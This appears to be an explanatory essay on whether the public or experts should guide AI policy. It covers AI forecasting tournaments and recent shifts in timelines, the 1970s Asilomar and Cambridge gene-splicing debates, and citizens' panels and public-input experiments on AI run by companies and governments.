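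On this evidence, most people expect less of AI than experts do, yet they are more worried about it in polls. They may doubt that AI will cure diseases and still expect to lose their jobs to it.

Experts can also misreport their own results, as the institute did with one from the panel. It first announced that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. It had actually asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030, and the average answer was 23 per cent. Someone who gave that answer could still be sure that most of the panel would not choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording after a reader of an online forum pointed out the error.

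One of the panel's forecasts has already faced a severe test. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Its *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median forecast as a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers.

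About a year later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. A 10 per cent forecast of an event that happens scores 0.81. Some panellists had given low figures because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so they may have been forecasting the prize committee's timetable more than the mathematics.

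The institute asked all three groups about AI's progress again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes the results. The first two rows concern software tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
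| Year AI can do tasks of eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI's effect on the United States over 20 years will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two forecasts.

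Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as the experts had. They had more to correct, because they had started with a lower estimate and had been more wrong in 2022. Revising an opinion when the evidence changes is a large part of forecasting skill, and the public did this least, hardly changing its estimate.

Better forecasts would not settle which policies to adopt. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers, while the public supported those measures as well as a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

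### The shorter timelines of November 2026

That spring, the panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrived this century. The superforecasters' median was 2047. To meet the strict definition, a system had to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

AI systems then produced a series of proofs over a summer and autumn, and several prominent forecasters sharply shortened their timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which had written the scenario "AI 2027", reported that all the update's authors now thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest dates had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The update's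 authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast. Earlier in the year he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

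The researcher Ege Erdil disagreed in a debate that Patel published later that month. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion in AI's abilities would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. That date is still ten years before the panel's median for artificial general intelligence, though the forecasters were not all predicting the same thing, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

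Patel's revision was reasonable after AI solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. But if a careful forecaster can move a date by several years after a few months of news, the earlier date was never a firm basis for policy, and the new one may not be either. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on its own estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, and outsiders can't easily check that estimate. Erdil may be right that progress in mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer, will not carry over quickly to the rest of the economy.

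The uncertainty matters for the argument from public ignorance. Many voters probably don't realise how little time is left, as a defender of narrow control may say, but most of the experts on the panel didn't expect this either. A government that had followed their median forecast in May would have planned for the middle of the century.

### Why good short-run forecasters may be wrong about extinction

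A forecaster's record is useful when new questions resemble the ones they have already answered. Superforecasters earned their name on questions that were mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Their record is weaker evidence of how well they can forecast human extinction, which has never happened and would leave no one to score the forecasts.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle the dispute either. The tournament's superforecasters implied a 99.62 per cent chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by then, and the experts implied 97 per cent, so the superforecasters would have given the outcome only 1.03 times the probability the experts gave it. Their Brier scores would be 0.00001 and 0.0009 respectively, both excellent. Survival would therefore barely reveal an estimate of extinction risk that was eight times too high or too low.

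Ordinary scoring may even favour forecasters who always predict that nothing will change. That rule did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who follows it can build up an excellent record and still miss the rare change that matters. This is no reason to prefer people who always predict disaster, since they would be wrong nearly every time.

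The institute checked whether the more accurate forecasters from 2022 held different views about long-term risk and found no significant connection. So far, the scores give no reason to favor either the worried experts or the calmer superforecasters. But they cover only 38 short-run questions, which makes them weak evidence for that comparison, and the next large batch of scores will not be ready until 2030.

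People also find tiny probabilities hard to handle. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, another of the institute's publications, notes that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. The survey of college graduates is an extreme example. The difference between 0.4 and 3 per cent may partly reflect how people use numbers, but this probably does not explain all of a disagreement that persisted through four months of argument.

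Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. They proposed, among other remedies, scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. In the 2022 tournament, those who did this best gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. But predicting other people's judgements is a different skill from predicting events, and forecasters who share a mistake would still score well.

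A more promising method is to look for near-term events that would change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift their views the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between them by about one point.

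## Citizens' panels on gene splicing and on AI

Most people who answer a poll about AI have had only a few minutes to think about it. Their mistakes show what an unprepared public believes, but not what the same people would conclude after months of reading and questioning experts. If time and information can remedy people's ignorance, that ignorance is a better reason to inform them than to exclude them. Lippmann doubted that education could keep up with public problems, and Dewey thought nobody could know whether he was right until people had the facts. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in 1976, when a board of residents studied gene-splicing research. Scientists had drawn up their own safety rules for that research the year before.

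### The scientists at Asilomar

Experts were the first to raise the alarm about gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, a technique for combining DNA from different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object because the work might put tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other laboratories soon learned to splice genes. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they could discuss the dangers.

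Scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss gene splicing. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that there were about 150 participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists, and that Paul Berg drew up the final invitation list himself. Sixteen journalists came after agreeing to file nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists were not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone", but the participants never formally discussed it.

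A few lawyers also attended. One of them, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that the legal experts had warned the scientists to take the lead in being careful, because otherwise others would step in who were less well informed and less "solicitous to the scientists' enthusiasm for the field". Only the first is a reason to keep someone out of a decision about safety, and caring less about the scientists' enthusiasm might even be an advantage.

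The scientists knew how to splice genes, but they lacked expertise in the danger they were judging, an outbreak of disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics. According to Fredrickson, they rather sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little.

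The conference agreed that most of the work could resume behind two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ran from P1, the least strict type of laboratory, to P4, the strictest. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based largely on these ideas.

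### The residents of Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected. After a newspaper reported the dispute, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, called public hearings. He told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, and asked whether scientists ever exercised poor judgement. Mark Ptashne, the biologist behind the laboratory, replied that the risk was purely hypothetical. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted five to four to set up a review board and to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, and that it later extended the halt.

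In a memorandum for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained that he had rejected a board of scientists because the issue came from a dispute among scientists, and he doubted he could find any who had not taken a side. He also rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because he thought they would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He chose residents instead, including a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. None of them did biological research, according to Cambridge Day.

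The board met twice a week for four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. The members could hire consultants and ask to see laboratory plans, so they did not have to rely on what either side chose to show them. They considered the risk to public health and left aside what they called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering.

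In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the P3 work go ahead, with more precautions than the NIH required. The council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and then adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none, as Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) differed from the federal rules in several ways:

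| Subject | Federal guidelines | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH funding | Everyone in the city |
| Specially weakened bacteria in P3 laboratories | For some experiments | For all experiments |
| Experiments needing stricter containment than that | Allowed in P4 laboratories | Banned |
| Oversight | A committee at each institution | The same, with a community member, plus a city committee |
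| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure |

Laboratories also had to train their staff, try to check whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' guts, and report unusual illnesses to the city.

Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, said it had done a "highly successful job educating itself", according to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was impressed, though he thought the rules for P3 laboratories were strict enough for P4 experiments. Wald's praise is stronger evidence than Meselson's because Wald's side had lost.

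Others were less happy. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that the city had forbidden work that the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote in a letter quoted in Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025). Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready. One of them, Walter Gilbert, feared delays and took his experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory. In 1977 Berg told a senator that the wider public debate had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues, according to the magazine Distillations.

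### Whether the board got it right

The scientists who had thought the danger small were right. Berg (1995) reported that researchers had done millions of experiments in twenty years with no documented hazard to public health. The board was therefore right to let the research continue, and its extra precautions probably prevented little or no harm. The same is probably true of many of the NIH's precautions, which the agency soon relaxed. Both the experts and the residents were too cautious, the residents slightly more so.

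Everyone involved may also have overlooked the risk of deliberate harm. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored bioterrorism. Neither the conference nor the board did much to correct this omission.

The Cambridge case is evidence against the harm premise. Local rules caused some delays but didn't drive the research away, and the Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were uncertain. The Genetics Institute, another young company, tried Somerville, which had no rules on gene splicing, but gave up on the site after about 200 residents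 turned up to question the plan. Scheffler argues from such cases that companies came to prefer strict but stable rules to the risk of a sudden ban. But Biogen also badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so nobody can say how much the rules helped.

The historian Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, thinks later writers turned Cambridge into a myth. The city had used citizens' committees before, and Leber argues that this one lacked the technical expertise to assess the risk. Harvard and MIT ran a publicity campaign and recruited famous scientists to write to the mayor. The public argument was largely between two groups of scientists. Harvard never used its new laboratory for P3 work because the NIH had relaxed its guidelines by the time the laboratory was finished.

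These are good objections to calling Cambridge a triumph of popular power. They weaken it less as evidence about whether non-experts can learn, since the board's lack of expertise made it a test of that. The publicity campaign is a bigger problem, because the side with better speakers may have persuaded the board. Cambridge Day reports that supporters of the research had the more polished argument, but also that the existing data favoured them. The extra precautions suggest that the members did not simply accept what the universities told them. Still, this was only one board, and the city manager handpicked its members.

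### What the AI companies asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants proposed 1,127 statements on a website and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers selected statements with wide support, merged and rewrote them as principles, and trained a model to follow them. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own.

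The model trained on the public's rules did as well as the comparison model in language and mathematics, and it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. This is evidence against the harm premise, at least for how a chatbot behaves in conversation. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on how to write such constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. The public's rules may therefore have had less effect on the model than the people who wrote them hoped.

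*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to majority rule, which could leave minorities with rules they dislike. The researchers partly guarded against this by favouring statements supported in each of the main groups of voters. A more important limitation here is that participants voted without hearing evidence or discussing the rules with each other, so the experiment shows what people already valued but not what they could learn.

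Anthropic did not promise to adopt the result. It kept its own constitution for Claude and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". OpenAI said from the start that the experiments would not bind its decisions, at least for now. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Rappler reports that in one team's experiment, people who took part in a session on AI policy became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. That is encouraging, but the studies of overconfidence showed that people's confidence in their own ability is poor evidence of it.

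Meta came closest to testing the effect of information. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford University on a deliberative poll about how AI chatbots should behave. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample, give people balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part.

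The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that some opinions changed substantially. Before the discussions, people who had never used chatbots were much less willing than users to let them be offensive. Gaps like this generally narrowed afterwards because both groups changed their views. In Dan Kahan's surveys, by contrast, people who knew more science disagreed more about climate change. The results may differ because Meta's participants were talking to people they disagreed with, or because no political party had a position on offensive chatbots.

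Participants in every country rated the event at least eight out of ten on average. This suggests they found it worthwhile, but they could have enjoyed the discussion without learning much, and any changes in their opinions may not have been improvements.

Meta also chose the questions. In its October 2024 forum, participants discussed how AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. It would have been hard to answer that question by saying Meta should not build such agents. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment was "very real", though it was still working out how to use the results.

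### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Governments, universities and patients' groups have organised smaller panels that spend longer on the subject. According to the consultancy Missions Publiques, the Belgian government held a panel of people drawn by lot over three weekends in 2024, during its presidency of the European Union. From September to December that year, 24 people sat on an Irish citizens' jury on AI in health care. Like the board in Cambridge, they wanted the technology but also wanted it supervised. They called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland" and asked for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

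In November 2025, a group of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals about AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents them with a survey of 734 people. Many of those consulted used AI heavily but still worried about cyberattacks, faked videos and privacy.

None of these panels could make law. Ireland has used citizens' assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage. A parliamentary committee there recommended one on AI and was still asking for it in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

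The subjects of these exercises also limit what we can conclude from them. Patients know a lot about what they want from a hospital, and anyone can tell whether a chatbot is rude. Judging whether a company could lose control of a superintelligent system is much harder, and neither the Irish jury nor Meta's forums tried. The Cambridge board is a closer comparison because it judged a danger that nobody had experienced, but its members could question biologists who had worked with the same bacteria for decades.

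### Objections to citizens' panels

Critics say that 24 or 40 people cannot speak for a country. A poll of 40 randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and a poll of 24 about 20, so a close vote on a panel of either size is weak evidence of national opinion. But a panel is also meant to hear different points of view, and even a small one is likely to include some minority views. If one person in ten holds an opinion, a random panel of 24 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one person who holds it, and a panel of 40 has a more than 98 per cent chance.

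That calculation assumes that everyone who is invited accepts. Most people decline, and those who accept probably have more spare time and more interest in the subject. Organisers can pay people to attend and choose among the volunteers to match the population by age, sex and education, but they can't include people who would never volunteer. Courts solve this problem by making jury service compulsory, but no government has done the same for panels on AI.

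Organisers can also steer a panel through the briefing. An oversight committee, as in Belgium, helps prevent this, as does letting members call their own witnesses, as in Cambridge. Some evidence suggests that people respond to reasons as well as to whoever is in charge. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that group opinion tended to shift towards views people had supported in discussion, and shifted more when they had justified those views well. Novel arguments were not linked to a larger shift. These findings are correlational, however, and a well-justified argument can still rest on a false claim that nobody in the room can spot.

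Panels are also slow. The Cambridge board needed about 100 hours of hearings and deliberation, and Meta published the results of its October 2023 forum the following April. By then, a company may have replaced the model that people discussed. This delay is a serious problem for advice on how dangerous a particular system is, but it matters less for questions of value, since people's views on privacy do not change with every new model.

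The most damaging charge is that companies use panels for show, after they have already made their decisions. The AI companies have not shown that this is false, because they chose the questions, kept the right to ignore the answers and continued building in the meantime. In Cambridge the council stopped the experiments while the board worked, and could have banned them permanently. Scientists who wanted to resume work therefore had to explain themselves. They set up stalls in the street, showed councillors round their laboratories and answered questions from a nun and a former mayor.
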